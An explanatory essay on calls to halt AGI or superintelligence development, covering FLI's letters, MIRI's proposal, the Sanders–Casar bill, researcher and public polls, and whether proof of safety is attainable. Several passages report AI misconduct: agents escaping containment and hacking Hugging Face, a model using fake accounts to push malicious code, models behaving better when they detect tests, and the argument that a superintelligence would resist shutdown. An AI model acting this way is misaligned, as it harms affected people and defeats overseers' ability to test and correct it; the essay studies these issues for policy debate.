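# Should research aimed at AGI be halted until proven safety and control methods exist?

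## What do calls to halt AGI research ask for?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. Some developers' definitions count only economically valuable work, while others include anything a human mind can do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and several of them say they aim to build AGI or superintelligence. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. The calls to halt AGI research start from the concern that nobody has yet shown how to align a system more capable than the people who oversee it.

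A halt stops a specified kind of AI research or training until some condition holds, such as proven safety. A pause is meant to be temporary, lasting for a fixed time or until specified rules are in place. A ban is a legal prohibition with no planned end. Campaigners and legislators often use the three words interchangeably, which hides large differences in what they want to stop.

The plainest version of the demand comes from a survey of researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, for its report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* paraphrases the proposition as halting AGI research until methods exist for fully controlling such systems. Seventy percent of respondents opposed it. AAAI was testing opinion and did not advocate a halt. The proposition covers research itself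 and specifies no time limit, technical threshold or enforcer. The best-known public campaigns have mostly proposed different limits.

### The six-month pause letter

The first call to reach a wide public was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks. The letter asked all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier. It said the pause should be public and verifiable, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. FLI did not explain how the pause would be verified. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

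This request was narrower than much of the argument around it implied. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the institute was not seeking a pause on all AI research and development, or on the use of products already on the market. The request applied to a very small pool of developers. Academic work on general intelligence could have continued, as could any training run below GPT-4's level. A practical advantage of limiting training is that a developer can estimate the size of a run before starting it, whereas many of a model's abilities are discovered only afterwards.

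The Decoder's list of signatories to the open letter included Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, Berkeley professor Stuart Russell, language-model critic Gary Marcus, three DeepMind researchers, Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Mila, Bengio's institute, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. The letter later gathered more than 30,000 signatures.

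No frontier lab paused, and Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, in July 2023. According to Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the letter gave governments a new sense of urgency about AI, but companies kept accelerating and invested heavily in infrastructure. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different text, a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. It ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war but contained no request to stop anything.

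### From large training runs to superintelligence

In its next major text, published in October 2025, FLI called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence and dropped both the six-month period and the comparison with GPT-4. Its release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives two conditions for lifting the prohibition: scientists must broadly agree that developers will proceed "safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support the project. The preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

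The scientific condition requires consensus, which experts could reach on strong evidence without a formal proof, much as they do about the safety of a vaccine. But a sizeable minority of doubters could keep the prohibition in place even after most of the field was satisfied, and FLI did not specify whose agreement counts or how to measure it.

Public support is a separate condition, so the prohibition would remain until the public accepted the project, even if every specialist agreed that a superintelligent system would stay under control. This makes sense given the harms FLI lists, which include economic displacement and the loss of civil liberties as well as extinction. A system under full control could still cause the first two, depending on who controlled it.

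Tens of thousands of people signed the statement, a more varied group than in 2023. Bengio and Wozniak signed again. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, joined them, as did Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump. A one-sentence statement makes such a coalition easier to assemble because people can support it for different reasons.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has worked out what an international prohibition might contain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities until development can proceed without the risk of catastrophe, while people keep access to existing, safe applications. The agreement would limit the scale of AI training and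 restrict certain research (MIRI, *New Report*). The research restrictions bring MIRI's proposal closer to a halt on research itself than FLI's 2023 letter came. MIRI bases its position on the forecast, repeated in its *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

Two protest groups make similar demands. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to pause training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its volunteers lobby politicians and hold lawful demonstrations. StopAI, a smaller group from the San Francisco Bay Area, wants a permanent ban on AGI. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices in non-violent civil disobedience.

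The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, assumes that people can delay superintelligence but cannot prevent it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the group proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making labs more open, and spreading power more widely among companies and countries. The group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended with human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

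*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to prevent runaway intelligence explosions. The danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. The deal allows about a decade for work on alignment. Even so, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Semafor described the plan as a temporary pause of frontier research, but much of it is closer to pacing, which means slowing frontier development through shared rules without stopping it.

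A September 2026 bill in the US Congress combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause. Its sponsors are Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The table compares their bill with the other demands.

| Who asks | What would stop | For how long | What would lift the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
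| Future of Life Institute, letter of March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | The end of the period, with shared safety protocols to be written in the meantime |
| No campaign; AAAI put the proposition to researchers for its 2025 report | Research aimed at AGI | No fixed term | Methods for fully controlling AGI systems |
| Future of Life Institute, statement of October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, plus strong public support |
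| MIRI, draft agreement of November 2025 | Large training runs and certain AI research, worldwide | Indefinitely | The ability to develop AI without risking catastrophe |
| AI Futures Project, plan of July 2026 | Runaway self-improvement; other frontier work slows | Until 2040 | About a decade of work on alignment under a US–China deal |
| Sanders and Casar, bill of September 2026: ban | Superintelligence, and systems with listed warning signs | Permanently | Nothing |
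| Sanders and Casar, bill of September 2026: pause | Development of advanced AI | Until a new regulator is ready | A staffed federal department with rules in force |

Most of these texts name superintelligence, and only the survey question mentions AGI. How much that matters depends on how soon superintelligence would follow AGI. If an AGI could do the work of AI researchers, it might produce superintelligence soon afterwards, and a ban that applied only to superintelligence could come too late. Anyone drafting such a ban therefore has to decide how early in AI development to intervene, and Sanders and Casar chose a very early stage.

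### The Sanders–Casar bill

Earlier in 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. According to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the bill opens with warnings from AI scientists and company chiefs and cites both FLI's 2023 letter and its 2025 statement.

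Sanders and Casar announced the newer proposal on 3 September, after a summer of incidents. In July, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes earlier promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay development if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The sponsors say the bill would hold the companies to those promises.

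The first part of Sanders and Casar's bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. Their September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By most definitions, a system that matches people in this way is AGI. The text introduced on 23 September sets a somewhat higher bar. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, which is still well short of FLI's "essentially all". A system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

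The second part would immediately pause work on advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, so the threshold is close to the one FLI proposed in 2023. Far more developers have crossed it since then. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could in principle happen without anyone having solved alignment. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

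Violators of the bill could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors propose a "corporate death penalty" (forced dissolution) for companies and compare the penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban through international agreements and export controls.

The bill's most far-reaching provision may be its ban on any system that shows even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the abilities to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Del Schlangen, in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), points out that another is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In their press release, the sponsors had said that current models automate research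 and hack into computers, which is also on the list. Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the frontier labs already run, and objects that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The bill's wording seems to support this reading. Casar correctly says that the bill would not pause all AI, but its permanent part would cover much more than its title suggests. A lab could wait out the pause, obtain a charter, and still be unable to run a model that speeds up its own research.

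Some AI lab employees want the bill to pass. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, names two endorsers. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that people should not gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking in a personal capacity, expects an existential catastrophe on the present path. Individual endorsements are little evidence of how common this view is among colleagues, and no evidence of company policy.

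According to the same report, the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Speaking at the United Nations that week, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and described superintelligence as a race to win. The bill also divided people who worry about the technology. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". Others, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

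As of December 2026 the bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has not become law. Pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which might attract some Republicans. The restriction would last until there is "better control on the situation". This would be a halt in the strict sense, with control as the condition for ending it, but it would cover only one method of reaching superintelligence and not the rest of AGI research. A few days before the interview was released, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research.

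## How many AI researchers and members of the public want a halt?

Most researchers who answered AAAI's question about a halt opposed it, while most Americans tell pollsters they support something similar. Part of the gap is a real difference in outlook. The rest comes from which questions were asked, who answered them, and when, since the best-known surveys of researchers are from 2023 and 2024.

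### The AAAI survey

Francesca Rossi of IBM, then AAAI's president, led a panel of 24 researchers who worked on the society's report from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The panel also invited the whole AAAI community to take a survey, and 475 people responded. According to AAAI, 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About 20% were students. 53% of respondents were from North America, 20% from Asia and 19% from Europe. Because so few respondents were corporate researchers, commercial self-interest is unlikely to explain most of the opposition to a halt.

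Most of the AI researchers surveyed opposed a halt, but most also favoured caution. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% opposed a halt and 82% thought that AGI developed by private companies should be under public control. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, when asked to choose between priorities, 77% put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% chose AGI. The AAAI panel summed up the answers on AGI as a "cautious yet forward-moving approach", according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*.

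In answer to another question, 76% of respondents said that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, which may help explain the 70%. People who hold that view have less reason to fear the next large model, and may see a halt on AGI research mainly as a restriction on basic science.

The 70% includes only people who opposed a halt, so the other 30% may include undecided people as well as supporters. Opponents may also have had different reasons. RTInsights suggests that some thought a halt would be unenforceable, though it gives no figure. The total doesn't separate people who would welcome a halt but think it impossible from people who think it a bad idea.

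The percentage is also based on fewer than 475 people, because AAAI let respondents choose which of the report's topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose embodied AI, such as robotics. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety, such as 58.75% and 49.38%, are consistent with 160 respondents, or about a third of the sample. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in the same range, about 150 to 260 people answered them, and the 70% represents between 100 and 180 researchers. Gizmodo was therefore probably wrong to describe the 76% as a share of all 475 respondents.

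AAAI warns about this self-selection in its chapter on embodied AI, and the warning applies equally to AGI. Researchers who chose the topic may have been unusually committed to AGI or unusually irritated by talk of it. The direction of the bias is hard to guess, although a good number may have been sceptics, given the 76%.

The survey is also dated, since AAAI published the results in March 2025, before most of the advances of 2025 and 2026. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The doubts about scaling look much weaker now, and any opposition to a halt that depended on them may have weakened too.

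### Larger surveys and milder questions

Two larger surveys asked researchers about the speed of AI development, without mentioning a halt. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran one of them in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey asked what speed of worldwide AI progress over a five-year period would make them most hopeful about humanity's future.

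Five percent of respondents chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Those who wanted faster progress slightly outnumbered those who wanted slower progress, by 39% to 35%, even though Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes a common objection to slowing down, that careful developers would lose ground to careless ones. Respondents could not choose a complete stop.

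The same researchers took the dangers seriously. 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, from machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Since only 35% preferred slower progress, many must have seen a real chance of catastrophe and still not wanted to slow down. This is probably because they also expected large benefits, as 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

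Some researchers thought the survey was alarmist. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later sat on the 2025 panel, explained why he had declined to take part. He said many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task. Almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to human survival. Katja Grace, who led the research, replied that it was important to find out whether most AI researchers shared the concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

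Dietterich's objection is strong against the extinction estimates but weaker against the question about speed, which respondents could answer without assuming superhuman machines or a catastrophe. If the surrounding questions did make respondents more fearful, the true share who wanted slower progress was probably below 35%.

Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, said that junior researchers may dominate the sample because busy senior people ignore survey invitations. Roughly one in seven of the about 20,000 researchers invited took part. But Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates and that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

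AI Impacts also found that wording can change experts' forecasts by decades. It asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The events are nearly the same, but the combined forecast reached 50% by 2047 for tasks and only by 2116 for occupations. Answers also depended on whether respondents gave a year for a set probability or a probability for a set year. For tasks, the first method put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. Given this sensitivity to wording, a single question about a halt is weak evidence of exactly how many researchers oppose one.

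O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, set out to avoid this focus on forecasts and extinction. In June and July 2024 they surveyed researchers who had recently published AI papers. They invited 99,516 people, had a response rate of 7.6%, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. More than three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Those who disagreed did not necessarily want development to slow down, since some could have been content with the current speed.

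Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. Growing confidence that AGI is coming may therefore not lead researchers to favour a halt, and could make some keener to proceed.

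When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse and misinformation each came up about three times as often. The researchers present this as a corrective to the attention extinction receives. But a respondent who gives extinction a 5% chance could easily name misinformation first, because it is already happening. The question allowed only one answer, so it couldn't measure how seriously people take other risks, and the 3% is compatible with the much higher level of concern in the AI Impacts survey.

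The London survey is more useful for comparing researchers with the public because it reused questions from British polls. Nine percent of the researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. O'Donovan and colleagues caution against reading such comparisons too precisely, since their sample was international, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to nationality alone.

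More recent evidence on researchers points towards greater concern. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report on interviews about self-improving AI with 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about how soon it would happen and how to govern it, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the lab researchers. Because the group was small and not randomly chosen, the figures are weak evidence of how common such views are.

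More than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026). Opinion may well have moved since 2023, when 35% preferred slower progress. But the newer figure combines people who want a stop with people who want a slower pace, and it concerns frontier development, which is narrower than AGI research. A researcher could therefore have opposed the halt in AAAI's question and still belong to this majority.

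### Polls of Americans

In October 2025, days before publishing its call to prohibit superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that 64% thought developers should suspend efforts to build superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or that such efforts should be banned outright. Because this figure combines both groups, the share who wanted only a suspension until safety is proven must be below 64% if anyone chose the ban.

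Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, polled more than 1,300 likely voters on the Sanders–Casar bill in September 2026. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported temporarily pausing advanced AI and permanently prohibiting superintelligence. Because voters gave a single answer on both measures, we can't tell which one attracted them or whether they would support either alone. The firm also released the poll before the sponsors introduced the bill in Congress, so voters were responding to a description of it.

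A poll that offers a different alternative can seem to show the opposite. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours stronger AI safety rules, found that a majority preferred safe deployment to a ban. The institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) also sets out the main argument against early regulation, that it would give up economic gains and lose ground to China.

The AI Policy Institute and Future of Life Institute results can be reconciled, because a person who wants superhuman AI suspended until it is proven safe could also prefer safe deployment to a permanent ban. Both polls let respondents choose safety, and few people would choose the opposite. Neither poll shows what the public would want if safety remained uncertain for many years, which is when a halt would matter most.

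Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) is a useful check because Pew does not campaign for or against AI. In February 2026, Pew asked US adults about the pace of AI without proposing any policy. Sixty-three percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure. Public unease is therefore widespread even when the question does not mention a ban. But the 63% figure cannot be counted as support for a halt, because someone who thinks AI is advancing too quickly might be satisfied with slower development.

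| Sponsor and date | Who answered | What the poll tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025, reported by SiliconANGLE | 2,000 US adults | Suspending superhuman AI until proven safe, or banning it | 64% chose one or the other |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace | 63% too quickly |
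| AIPI, June 2026 | US voters | Safe deployment against a ban | A majority for safe deployment |
| Data for Progress, September 2026, reported by Common Dreams | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Pausing advanced AI and permanently banning superintelligence | 68% in favour |

Polls that anyone can join are less reliable still. *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 46% of the 1,787 readers who answered an online poll by the science news site Live Science wanted to stop AI development now, and another 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards existed. The combined 76% is higher than in any of the polls in the table, but readers with strong views are the most likely to vote, so it is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. The split is more informative because it shows a large disagreement, hidden by the combined figure, over whether to stop immediately or only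 delay until safeguards exist.

A poll sponsored by advocates can still be accurate. The Future of Life Institute and Data for Progress both found majorities of around two-thirds, and Pew's result makes it unlikely that wording alone created the concern. Such polls can show that a proposal is popular when described in a particular way, but the sponsor chooses the description and the alternatives, and can decide which results to publish. A majority in favour is also weak evidence of how strongly people hold the view, or of whether they would keep it after hearing that a halt might delay new medicines or help China.

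The Future of Life Institute proposes prohibiting superintelligence until there is strong public support for building it. If officials measured that support with a poll, whoever wrote the question would have considerable influence over when the prohibition ended.

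## Is proof of safety a reasonable condition, and is waiting for it worth the cost?

Most Americans in the polls favored suspending work on superhuman AI until it is proven safe. Whether that condition is sensible depends on what would count as proof and what people would lose while waiting for it.

### The argument for waiting

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's founder and its president, made the best-known case for waiting in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). MIRI's *The Problem* gives much the same reasoning at article length. It comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

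1. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them, and have no method for giving a system a particular goal or for checking which goal it ended up with.
2. A superintelligence would pursue its goals persistently. For almost any goal, it would do better by gaining resources and by preventing people from changing it or switching it off.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could defeat any attempt to stop it, so developers could not learn from the first serious failure.
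4. Good behaviour by a system that has no chance of taking over is poor evidence of how it would behave if it had one.
5. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence, at least until scientists broadly agree that it would not destroy humanity.

The first premise follows from how training works. Developers score a system's outputs and adjust its internal numbers until the scores improve. This rewards behaviour, and many different goals could produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people only for reproducing, yet people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food. Those cravings were a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed.

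The third premise is probably the most disputed. If systems about as capable as people were in use for several years before far more capable ones arrived, developers would see many failures that they could survive and correct. MIRI replies that developers would learn the wrong lessons from such failures, because a weak system has no real opportunity to seize power. It compares this to judging whether a candidate would abuse high office by watching them play a board game.

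MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive policy response. Even a much smaller chance of an uncorrectable failure could justify some delay.

Supporters of a halt often cite Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have endorsed less than a halt until safety is proven. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the later call to prohibit superintelligence, but Hinton declined to sign the pause letter, arguing that people in China would carry on if Americans stopped. MIRI quotes Hinton as calling a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years reasonable and, in April 2024, as putting the existential threat above 50%. Bengio has since founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI without goals of its own, which suggests he thinks safe designs are achievable.

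Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, rejects the premise. He has argued that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that it is premature to worry about controlling superintelligence when no one has a design for a system as clever as a house cat. In his view, engineers would make future systems safe by building guardrails into the objectives those systems pursue.

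The claim that the danger is remote looks much weaker at the end of 2026, when AI is already speeding up the frontier labs' own research. The claim about design is more interesting, but designers of guardrails still have to specify what the system must not do, which is the same problem as in MIRI's first premise. The frontier labs are also not building the kind of system LeCun describes. If safety depends on a different design, that is a reason to switch designs before developing the current one further.

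### What would count as proof?

Mathematical proof is the strictest standard, and some software meets it. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, always behaves as its written specification requires, assuming the hardware works. For a simpler program, such as one that sorts a list, the specification might be that the output contains the same items as the input, in order. A proof would cover every possible input, including those nobody has tried.

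Researchers have also proved narrow facts about small neural networks. One team proved that networks for avoiding aircraft collisions would never give certain kinds of wrong advice within a stated range of conditions. But nobody has written a comparably precise specification of "safe". Whether a language model's text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next, so a full specification would have to describe much of the world as well as the program. MIRI worked on part of this problem years ago, and the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* listed how to "formally specify beneficial goals" among three formidable challenges.

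In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed a partial solution in which developers would write a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and a list of unacceptable effects, then prove that the system avoids those effects within the model. This seems plausible for a system that controls a power grid. For a general assistant, the proof would be only as reliable as the model, and no one has a model that covers everything such an assistant might affect.

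A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Unlike a proof, it can leave some risk, as long as its writers say how much. Aviation regulators, for example, expect a catastrophic system failure on an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to this form. It bases an overall rating on numbered claims, such as that undetected severe misalignment is "very unlikely" to pervade its models' behaviour. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The company cited greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

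One strength of the method is that the rating could get worse. But "very unlikely" is a much weaker claim than one in a billion, and Anthropic was assessing its own product. A government that required a safety case before ending a halt would have to set the acceptable level of risk and find an independent judge.

The condition that MIRI and the Future of Life Institute actually propose is scientific consensus, but scientists would still need proofs or safety cases to agree about. MIRI itself doubts that the research community could tell a sound alignment plan from a fatal one, even with a well-funded crash programme. If MIRI is right, a consensus among the same researchers would not be very reassuring.

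Requiring a mathematical proof of safety is unreasonable because nobody can state the theorem to be proved. Requiring a safety case with a stated level of risk is much more reasonable, and is roughly what governments do for nuclear reactors. The AAAI survey's wording, "fully controlling" AGI, is closer to a demand for proof, which may have put off some researchers who would have accepted a safety case.

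### Tests that a model can recognise

Any safety case for a neural network has to rely heavily on tests, and these are becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behaviour in those cases is weak evidence of how the model would behave without that suspicion, and only 4% of cases are left for checking. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that a deceptive model could appear harmless when tested and behave differently in use.

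The 96% figure does not show that the model behaved well only for the test. A model that identifies every situation as a possible test, including ordinary use, might behave equally well in both settings. Researchers would need to check whether identifying a possible test changes what the model does.

There is some evidence that a model can behave better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative because the work took a couple of days and these figures cover a single task,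 but such a large change from one version to the next is still worrying.

Anthropic has found similar evidence in its own audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that the company found awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. The finding counts slightly against MIRI's first premise, because the investigators detected the awareness in the model's internal activity without having to rely on what it wrote. But detecting one state of mind, if that is the right phrase, is much easier than verifying a goal.

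A model's written output can be a poor guide to whether it has detected a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

Good test results are harder to interpret when a model may know it is being tested. During a recent AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. AISI itself says that alignment "is not solved". Until researchers can settle questions like why the newer models behaved better, a safety case built mainly on behaviour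 in tests should not satisfy a strict condition.

### Could a conditional halt become permanent?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thinks no amount of research will let people fully control a superintelligence. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that this is partly because people cannot predict the decisions of an agent more intelligent than themselves. He adds that a system making billions of decisions has to make only one serious mistake to cause a disaster. He also offers a logical puzzle in which a perfectly obedient AI receives the order "disobey" and has no way to comply.

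The puzzle shows that perfect obedience is incoherent, not that AI is dangerous. The argument from prediction is also weaker than it looks, because people might be able to trust the results of a system whose individual decisions they could not foresee, just as a beginner can predict that a chess program will win without being able to predict its moves. The point about repeated decisions is stronger, because even a tiny error rate adds up over time.

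If Yampolskiy is right only that perfect control is impossible, developers could still reduce the risk to a low level and make a successful safety case. A halt that required perfect control would needlessly last forever. If he is also right that the risk will always be intolerable, MIRI's premises support a permanent halt, and its advocates would do better to call it a ban.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the danger, now warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a brief moratorium could become a "de facto permaban". He compares the decision to getting into cold water. A swimmer who balks today will probably balk tomorrow, because the shock always comes before the pleasure. The people in charge may also tend to be neither very old nor very ill, which would give them good personal reasons to wait, and their successors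 would be in the same position.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement of AGI, unless one dominant actor or an international body controlled the timing. This is a problem for advocates of a halt, because a treaty that worked well would remove that competition and make endless postponement more likely. Bostrom thinks a rule allowing AGI once it meets safety standards is better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that anyone could write the standards precisely enough.

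Genetic engineering offers an encouraging precedent. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments, and the following year a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with rules matched to the risk of each experiment. The biologists asked for adequate containment and did not wait for proof of safety. However, they could draw on long experience of handling dangerous microbes, and nobody has comparable experience with superintelligence.

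MIRI would reply to Bostrom that a very long halt is acceptable. It thinks alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. There is a strong argument for waiting, because a later government can lift a halt but nobody can undo an extinction. However, lifting the halt later would not help the people who die during it, and Bostrom's main argument is about them.

### How much risk is worth accepting?

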